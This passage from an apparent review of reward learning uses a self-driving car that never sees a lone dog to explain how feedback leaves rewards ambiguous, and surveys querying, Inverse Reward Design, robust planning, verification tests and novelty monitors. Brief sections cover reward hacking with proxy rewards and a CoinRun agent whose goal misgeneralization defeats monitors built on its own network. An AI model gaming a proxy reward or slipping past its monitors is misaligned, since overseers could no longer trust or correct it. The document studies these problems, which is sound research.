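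In the test, the robot had to avoid the laptop but not the cup. The models trained on corrections to the robot's motion all learned to avoid the area where the laptop and cup had originally stood, rather than the laptop itself. When trained on edits that moved the laptop away, the relational model learned nearly the correct feature, the graph models avoided too wide an area, and the original method failed to connect the feature with the laptop.

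The relational model was not better at everything. In another test, the robot had to avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup. After the researchers added traces with a closed cup, marked to show that every position was equally good, the graph models had almost no error for the closed cup.

Ngui and colleagues generated all the traces themselves and leave a user study to future work. Their result shows that the right edit contains the missing information, but not that people would make that edit. For example, someone who pushes the laptop and the cup aside together does not resolve the ambiguity. FERRET also learns what to avoid, but does not yet learn how important it is to avoid it.

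An engineer could apply the same idea to driving. A simulator replays the car driving past a person with a dog, and a driver edits the scene until driving on would be acceptable. If the driver deletes the person first and then finds that the dog must be deleted too, the edits show that dogs matter by themselves, because the scene between the two edits contains only a dog. Nobody has to plan that scene, but it never appears if the driver deletes the dog first or both at once.

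### Asking for particular demonstrations

Merker and colleagues use their model of uneven attention, in which people are more reliable about some features than others, to decide what to ask. If a person controls a feature carefully, it should vary little from one demonstration to the next, whereas a neglected feature should vary a lot. Their method, ambiguity-sensitive querying, has four steps:

1. Measure how much each feature varies across the first demonstrations.
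2. Compare this with simulated demonstrations that either optimise the feature or ignore it, and find the set of features the person most probably neglected. If there may be irrelevant features, a language model removes them beforehand.
3. Give the person a sentence such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and request more demonstrations.
4. Infer the weights from all the demonstrations. Treat the person as reliable about the named features in the new ones, and about the remaining features in the old ones.

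In a simulated version of their coffee task, the robot had to keep the cup upright, stay low, and avoid a laptop and a person. Simulated demonstrators first gave ten demonstrations that ignored one or two of these four features. They then gave up to five more that concentrated on the features the method selected, and they always followed these requests exactly. When they had ignored one feature, the method recovered more reward than requests about random features did, whichever feature it was. It also did better with two ignored features, though how much better depended on the pair. With four irrelevant objects added to the scene, it did at least as well as random requests in every comparison.

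The researchers then ran a study with 12 people and a real robot arm. Each participant gave three demonstrations per task under three conditions. The change in reward is measured on a normalised scale, so 0.021 is about 2% of the full range.

| What participants received first | Change in reward | Workload score | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| A run of the robot's current behaviour | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
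| The name of the neglected feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

Only naming the feature improved the reward, and its advantage over the other two conditions was statistically significant, while the differences in workload and preference were not. But the gain depended on the separate reliabilities in step 4. Without them, the demonstrations that followed an explanation changed the reward by −0.017, about the same as in the other conditions. When Merker and colleagues applied the separate reliabilities to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. They argue that only the explanation justifies this step, because otherwise the learner can't know what the person was concentrating on.

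The explanations in the study always named the right feature, so the study didn't test whether the method can find that feature from real people's demonstrations. The participants had also heard all four goals in advance, so they only needed a reminder of something they already knew, which is easier than noticing something nobody had considered.

Variance can't show that two features always move together. If drivers stop for every person with a dog, they drive past no people and no dogs on every journey. Neither count varies, and the method treats that as evidence of careful attention, so it wouldn't prompt a question about dogs, whether or not the drivers care about them. Features that never appear, such as the lava in LavaLand, also have zero variance. Merker and colleagues mention constant features as one cause of ambiguity, but their signal would probably miss them.

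More careless drivers would make both numbers vary, and the method might then identify people and dogs together. New demonstrations on the same streets would still show only pairs. Merker and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation treats the features' variances as independent, although features are often correlated in practice.

### Naming what matters

An instruction can direct the learner to a feature before any ambiguity arises. In Masked IRL, by Hwang and colleagues, each demonstration comes with an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". A language model reads it and marks each of the 19 numbers that describe the scene as relevant or irrelevant. During training, the method adds random noise to one irrelevant number at a time and penalises any change in the reward:

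penalty = Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ)·|r(s with noise in number j) − r(s)|,

where mⱼ is 1 if number j is relevant and 0 if not. Training minimises the ordinary IRL error plus λ times this penalty.

In simulation, a version without the penalty needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to perform as well. On a real robot arm, two experts gave 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 preferences. The researchers measured how much true reward the robot lost by using the learned reward to choose its paths. With the penalty, this loss was 44.8% lower than without it when the language model supplied the marks, and 59.4% lower when the marks were perfect.

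People often give incomplete instructions. When an instruction is vague, such as "Stay away", another language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points to infer what the person was avoiding. Its suggestions included the right instruction 76.4% of the time. The table shows how good the relevance marks were.

| Instruction | Marked relevant and truly relevant | Relevant numbers found |
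|---|---|---|
| Clear | 79% | 100% |
| Vague | 53% | 91% |
| Vague, then clarified | 71% | 88% |

Using demonstrations to clarify an instruction has the same weakness as the demonstrations themselves. If a person and a dog stand side by side, a path that avoids one also avoids the other, so comparing paths can't show which one the instruction refers to.

If the language model marks an irrelevant number as relevant, the learner can still use a misleading feature, as it could have without the marks. The opposite mistake is to mark a relevant number as irrelevant, and training then pushes the learner to ignore something that matters. Hwang and colleagues compared their penalty with a stricter method that sets every number marked irrelevant to zero. With marks from the language model, the stricter method did badly, especially as the number of demonstrations grew, because it had deleted information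 the learner needed. The penalty did much better because demonstrations can outweigh it.

But demonstrations can outweigh a wrong mark only if they contain evidence against it. In these experiments, object positions varied between scenes. On streets where people and dogs always appear together, the weights (4, 4) and (8, 0) fit the demonstrations equally well. Suppose the instruction is "Stop for pedestrians" and the language model marks dogs as irrelevant. Noise between 0 and 1 in the dog feature changes the reward by 2 on average under (4, 4) and not at all under (8, 0). Any positive λ then favours (8, 0), and more drives of the same kind won't change that.

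Even a correct mark may not make the learner use a feature. If the instruction is "Stop for pedestrians and dogs", the language model marks both as relevant and the penalty applies to neither, so the learner can give weight to dogs but doesn't have to.

People can also explain individual choices. *Tell me why* describes an earlier method, by Basu and colleagues (2018), in which people select the features that influenced their choice between two journeys. The paper criticises this method for working only with weighted-sum rewards. Hwang and colleagues, who ran the two-cube experiments, instead attach a free-text reason to each comparison, for example that the robot picked up the large box.

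A language model turns the reason into a vector ψ, and a trainable network turns each journey into a vector φ. The method splits φ into a part along ψ and a remainder:

φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²)ψ, φ⊥ = φ − φ∥.

Training makes the part along ψ account for the person's choice. One version also pushes the remainder to give both journeys the same reward, which should keep the cubes' colour from influencing the comparison. A looser version only encourages the part along ψ to make a bigger difference than the remainder. When correlations changed after training, the learned rewards were up to 1.5 times as accurate as those from the comparison methods.

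A true reason can be incomplete. A driver who stops for a person with a dog will probably mention only the person, because the person is reason enough. The strict version would push the dog's contribution towards zero, even if the driver would also have stopped for a dog alone.

### Which of these would reveal the lone dog?

Suppose the recordings contain only pairs and empty roads, and nobody on the project has thought of lone dogs.

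| Input | Would the gap come to light? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked explanations | Yes, if the tester notices that dogs have no weight | 64 rankings in the weighted-sum experiments |
| Feature traces | No, someone has to decide to teach the car about dogs | Several traces per feature, then demonstrations |
| Scene edits | Only if someone removes the person and leaves the dog | A simulator with scenes people can edit |
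| Demonstrations chosen by variance | No | Three demonstrations of about 17 seconds per task in the user study |
| Instructions and reasons | Only if someone mentions dogs or the language model marks them as relevant | A sentence per demonstration or comparison |

Ranked explanations are the most promising because the tester reviews a list that already includes dogs, and recognising a wrong entry is easier than thinking of a missing situation. This advantage shrinks as the list grows, and a tester with hundreds of features to check could easily overlook a zero beside one of them.

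A computer could shorten the list by counting, for each ordered pair of features, how often the first appears without the second. With 20 features this gives 380 counts, and the count for "dog without person" would be zero. The engineer could then ask the drivers whether they would stop for a dog with nobody around. Merker and colleagues suggest a similar extension, in which the robot names the uncertain features and asks whether they matter before it requests any demonstrations. Answering takes a few seconds and doesn't require a real dog on the road, though what drivers say they would do may differ from what they do in traffic.

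The count, like most of the methods in the table, fails if the car's software reports a person with a dog as a single object.

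## What can be done when the ambiguity remains at deployment?

When the car goes into use, the recordings may still fit several rewards, because nobody asked about lone dogs or because the answers left some doubt. The learner can keep all of these rewards instead of picking one, and choose actions that are tolerable under each.

The three settings of the weights predict the same behaviour when people and dogs always appear together, and we assume here that they are equally likely. The table gives the penalty for each action when the car meets a lone dog.

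| Weights (w_h, w_d) | Drive on | Stop |
|---|---|---|
| (8, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| (4, 4) | 4 | 1 |
| (0, 8) | 8 | 1 |
| Average | 4 | 1 |

A car that kept only (8, 0) drives on. If it instead averages over the three settings, its expected loss is 4 for driving on and 1 for stopping, so it stops.

Averaging doesn't make a car cautious, though. This car behaves exactly like one with the single reward (4, 4), and its choice depends on probabilities that the engineer can't get from the recordings. If the engineer had given (8, 0) a probability of 80% and (4, 4) 20%, driving on would have an expected penalty of 0.8, and the car would drive past the dog.

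### Treating the given reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) studies rewards that an engineer writes by hand. In its example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She has only maps without lava in mind. A reward that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour on those maps, so the missing penalty is not evidence that she doesn't mind lava. The robot should therefore treat her reward as evidence only of what she wants in the training environment.

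Let w̃ be the weights Alice writes down and w the weights that express what she wants. Let φ̃ be the feature totals that the robot collects in the training environment when it plans with w̃. The model assumes that she writes w̃ with probability

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃),

so she probably writes a reward that leads to behaviour she values there. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for every w. One approximation treats her reward as if it were β demonstrations with feature totals φ̃ and runs ordinary IRL on them. The result has the same ambiguity as real demonstrations. If someone settles on (8, 0) after considering only pairs, then (4, 4) and (0, 8) remain exactly as probable as (8, 0), provided they were equally probable beforehand.

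The robot samples candidates from this distribution and chooses the journey whose worst score under any of them is highest. This rule needs a reference point, because shifting a candidate's scores can change the robot's choice. With the costs in the table, the worst score is −8 for driving on and −1 for stopping, so the car stops. If each candidate's scores are shifted so that driving on always scores 0, no candidate's preferences change, but stopping now scores −1, 3 and 7. The worst score for stopping is then below 0, so the car drives on. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points and got the best results with the average feature totals from training, though they expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

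"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in Lavaland, a simulated grid. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In one version, the robot had a separate feature for lava. In another, two sensors agreed about every type of terrain in training, but at test time one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. A robot that took the written reward literally could head for the lava, whereas the cautious robot, which used the paper's method, went to a target that both sensors recognised. The cautious robot entered lava less often than the literal one in both versions.

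Two harder versions gave the robot 50 raw measurements for each square and no terrain labels. When the written reward was a weighted sum of those measurements, the results followed much the same pattern. When the robot first classified each square as dirt, grass or target, every method did much worse. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as the target. The cautious robot had to infer a weighted-sum reward that matched behaviour planned on the classified terrain, which was harder because classification transforms the measurements non-linearly.

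Comparing each action with the best action under the same candidate reward requires no reference point. In the table, driving on then loses at most 7 and stopping loses at most 1. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose minimising this worst-case loss. They observe that most methods pick an arbitrary reward from those that fit and don't estimate the loss if that reward is wrong.

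The smallest achievable worst-case loss also measures how inadequate the data are for the intended use. Here it is 1. If stopping on a fast road carried a penalty of 5, the best choice would be to drive on, with a possible loss of 3. An engineer who can't accept that loss needs more feedback. The method also needs limits on the weights, since the recordings of pairs fix only the sum of the weights and would allow a dog weight of 1,000.

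### How much weight should the bad cases get?

Planning for the worst case ignores how probable it is. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, instead train a policy to maximise

λ·(average return) + (1 − λ)·(average return in the worst cases),

where the worst cases are the candidate rewards under which the policy does worst, up to a fixed share of the total probability. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) had introduced this objective for small problems. With the 80% and 20% probabilities above, driving on costs 0.8 on average and 4 in the worst tenth of cases. At λ = 0.5 the combined cost is 2.4, so the car stops.

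Javed and colleagues tested the method on a robot that was meant to collect rubbish and stay out of a grey border area. The robot learned from three comparisons between journeys. Being in the white area was highly correlated with the preferred journey but was not the reason for the preference. In a second task, an arm had to reach a target, and no demonstration entered a certain region of the table. During testing, that region sometimes lay between the arm and the target.

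| How the planner used the comparisons | Rubbish collected | Steps in the unknown region | Steps on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely reward only | 2.6 | 28.4 | 16.8 |
| Average reward | 1.6 | 13.5 | 94.5 |
| Average and worst cases | 8.4 | 1.7 | 102.0 |

The last two rows start from the same kind of distribution over rewards, so the difference comes mainly from planning. The average reward gave roughly equal weight to rubbish and to the white area, so the robot had little incentive to collect anything. Many candidates gave the white area negative weight, and a policy that only stayed there scored badly under those candidates. The unknown region had candidate weights from −1 to +1, as would a dog that never appeared alone, and their average happened to be positive.

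For the rubbish task, Javed and colleagues report the best λ, which someone without the true reward couldn't identify. Even in the worst cases, more caution doesn't always help. In a navigation task, training with λ = 0 was unstable, and the resulting policy did worse than the λ = 0.2 policy on both parts of the objective.

Later work computes caution in other ways. In a grid in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a route through a square of unknown reward scores 8.0 and the way round scores 5.2. Subtracting two standard deviations from the reward lowers the first score to 2.7, so the agent goes round. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026), which concerns rewards learned from human feedback, derives the pessimistic reward

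−τ log E[exp(−r/τ)],

which is never higher than the average. For driving past the lone dog it is −6.1 at τ = 2, between the average of −4 and the worst case of −8. A smaller τ moves it towards the worst case.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, don't list candidates at all. They consider every reward that has a correlation r with the given one on the situations a trusted policy visits. If the given reward has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on those situations, a new policy with average reward m improves on the trusted policy by at least

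r·m − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − m²),

where χ² measures how much the new policy's visits differ from the trusted policy's. With r = 0.9 and m = 1, the guaranteed change is +0.46 at χ² = 2 and −0.41 at χ² = 10. Their policies had better worst-case returns than an earlier method across five simulated tasks.

The guarantee doesn't apply if the new policy enters situations the trusted policy never visits, because the reward there could be arbitrarily bad. In theory that risk should keep the new policy away from them, but a neural network has to recognise such situations first. Liu and colleagues suspect theirs missed some, and they leave the problem open.

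### Stopping for plastic bags

Suppose the learner thinks there is a 30% chance that any unfamiliar object matters, with a penalty of 4 for driving past one that does. Driving past a plastic bag then has an expected penalty of 1.2, which exceeds the penalty of 1 for stopping, so the car stops. It would stop at any probability above 25%, and a worst-case planner would stop at any probability above zero. Small probabilities also add up. Driving past six unfamiliar objects with a 5% chance each has the same expected penalty as driving past the bag.

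If one scene in ten contains harmless litter, stopping for it adds a loss of 100 per 1,000 scenes. Ignoring lone dogs adds a loss of 150 per 1,000 scenes at site B but only 0.3 at site A, so stopping for litter at site A would do far more harm than the error it guards against. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note a related drawback: a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids good things, such as a pot of gold.

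Engineers can limit this by ruling out implausible candidates. One version by Liu and colleagues considers only weighted sums of known features, but its advantage shrank when the true reward involved features they had left out. *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields* (2025) combines human videos with prior knowledge from a language model about how objects interact. If such knowledge lowered the probability for plastic bags to 5%, the expected cost would fall to 0.2 and the car would drive on. But if the language model also put lone dogs below 25%, the car would drive past them too.

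Cautious planning doesn't help when every candidate reward lacks the right feature. If the software has no category for a lone dog, all the candidates score the scene as if the road were empty, so there is no disagreement to trigger caution. The same happens if the camera misses the dog or the software labels it as a bag that the car has learned to ignore.

### Checking the reward before use

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, design a "driver's test" for a robot that has already learned its reward. The tester's own reward determines the best action in each state, and each comparison with a worse action gives an inequality that the robot's weights must satisfy. For a tester with weights (4, 4), these are:

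- w_h + w_d > 1, from a person with a dog;
- w_h > 1, from a person alone;
- w_d > 1, from a dog alone.

A car with weights (8, 0) fails only the last inequality. Passing the whole test guarantees that a robot acts as well as possible by the tester's standards, but only in the environment that supplied the inequalities. If dogs are never alone in that environment, the test doesn't include the last inequality, and the car passes.

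The guarantee also assumes that the robot plans perfectly for its reward, that the reward is a weighted sum of features the tester shares, and that the tester knows the right weights. The tester must be able to query the robot's reward, its values or its preferences between journeys, because observed actions alone can't give an exact guarantee. Brown and colleagues prove that two specially built environments are enough to verify a robot for every environment with the same states and reward, but the tester would need complete freedom to design them and access to the robot's whole policy.

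A tester who can't write down the weights can answer comparison questions instead, and software can turn the answers into a test. In a driving simulator with simulated answers, the best tests classified every reward correctly, and one of them needed only six questions. In a pilot study with human answers, the resulting test was 72% accurate.

Engineers can also build scenes that separate the suspected features and watch what the car does. If it stops in 59 out of 59 lone-dog scenes, they can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 5% of such scenes. To show a failure rate below 0.1% with the same confidence, they would need about 3,000 scenes without a failure. These figures hold only for scenes like the ones tested, and engineers must first suspect that dogs and people need to be tested separately. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive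 framework for validating driving rewards, only a set of eight manual checks. It suggests starting with software that generates critical scenarios.

### Monitoring for new combinations

Building a monitor takes less foresight, because it only needs a record of which feature combinations occurred in training. With 20 yes-or-no features there are 190 pairs, each with four possible combinations, so a table of 760 entries is enough. When the car encounters a dog without a person, the monitor finds that entry empty and raises an alarm. If the car's perception is right, the monitor catches every new pairwise combination of the named features. It won't catch a new combination of three features whose pairs are all familiar, a familiar scene changed by an unnamed feature such as ice, or a combination that occurred too rarely in training to determine the reward weights.

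Most new combinations of features are harmless, so a monitor that flags every one would raise many false alarms. The car could ignore an alarm if all its candidate rewards lead to the same action. This only works if the candidates are varied enough to lead to different actions in the cases that matter.

A monitor that relies on the network it is supposed to check can fail for the same reason as the network. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested a CoinRun agent that had learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Letting it ask an expert agent for help in the test levels raised its score. But when uncertainty about the next action triggered the requests, the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. Monitors that checked for unusual images or unusual activity inside the agent's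 network did better, but no better than asking equally often at random.

Trinh and colleagues then trained a monitor on the test levels, which a real project couldn't do. When this monitor had the screen as input, it asked for help 11.4% of the time with the coin in view and never otherwise. When it had only the agent's internal representation, its requests didn't depend on where the coin was. The agent had probably never learned to represent the coin, because it could succeed in training without it. A car that learned to ignore dogs might also fail to represent them, so its monitor should use a separate detector.

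### Asking a person

With the three equally likely settings, the car stops for every lone dog, which is unnecessary only under (8, 0). A correct answer about dogs therefore saves a third of a unit per lone dog on average, or about 17 units per 1,000 scenes at site B and 0.03 at site A. If every remaining candidate gave dogs a weight between 4 and 8, the answer would have no value, because the car would stop anyway. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies this principle when choosing questions and doesn't request precise rewards in states already identified as ones to avoid.

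In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot shows people pairs of simulated journeys and asks which they prefer. Before asking, it sorts the features into well taught, neglected and irrelevant. It keeps what the demonstrations showed about the well-taught features, discards what they seemed to show about the neglected ones, and assumes the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then chooses the questions it expects to learn most from. After five questions, this recovered 13% more reward in simulation than the standard method, which doesn't sort the features. In a study with 12 people, both the sorting and an explanation of which feature to watch improved the result.

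The study used the correct sorting of features, which a real robot would have to work out. In simulation, the robot sometimes listed a well-taught feature as neglected, and its reward was worse until the answers to its questions made up for the lost information. Listing dogs as irrelevant would be more serious, because the robot would then be confident that their weight is near zero and have little reason to ask about them.

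Questions about simulated scenes can cover lone dogs without putting one in danger, but people have to answer them before the car needs to act. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 69 metres while a remote operator takes five seconds to reply. The car therefore has to brake before asking, and the answer can only shorten the stop or help it respond to the next dog. Handing control to a person in the car has the same problem if that person needs several seconds to take in the scene. On a fast road, where an unexpected stop can itself cause a crash, the car may have no safe action while it waits.
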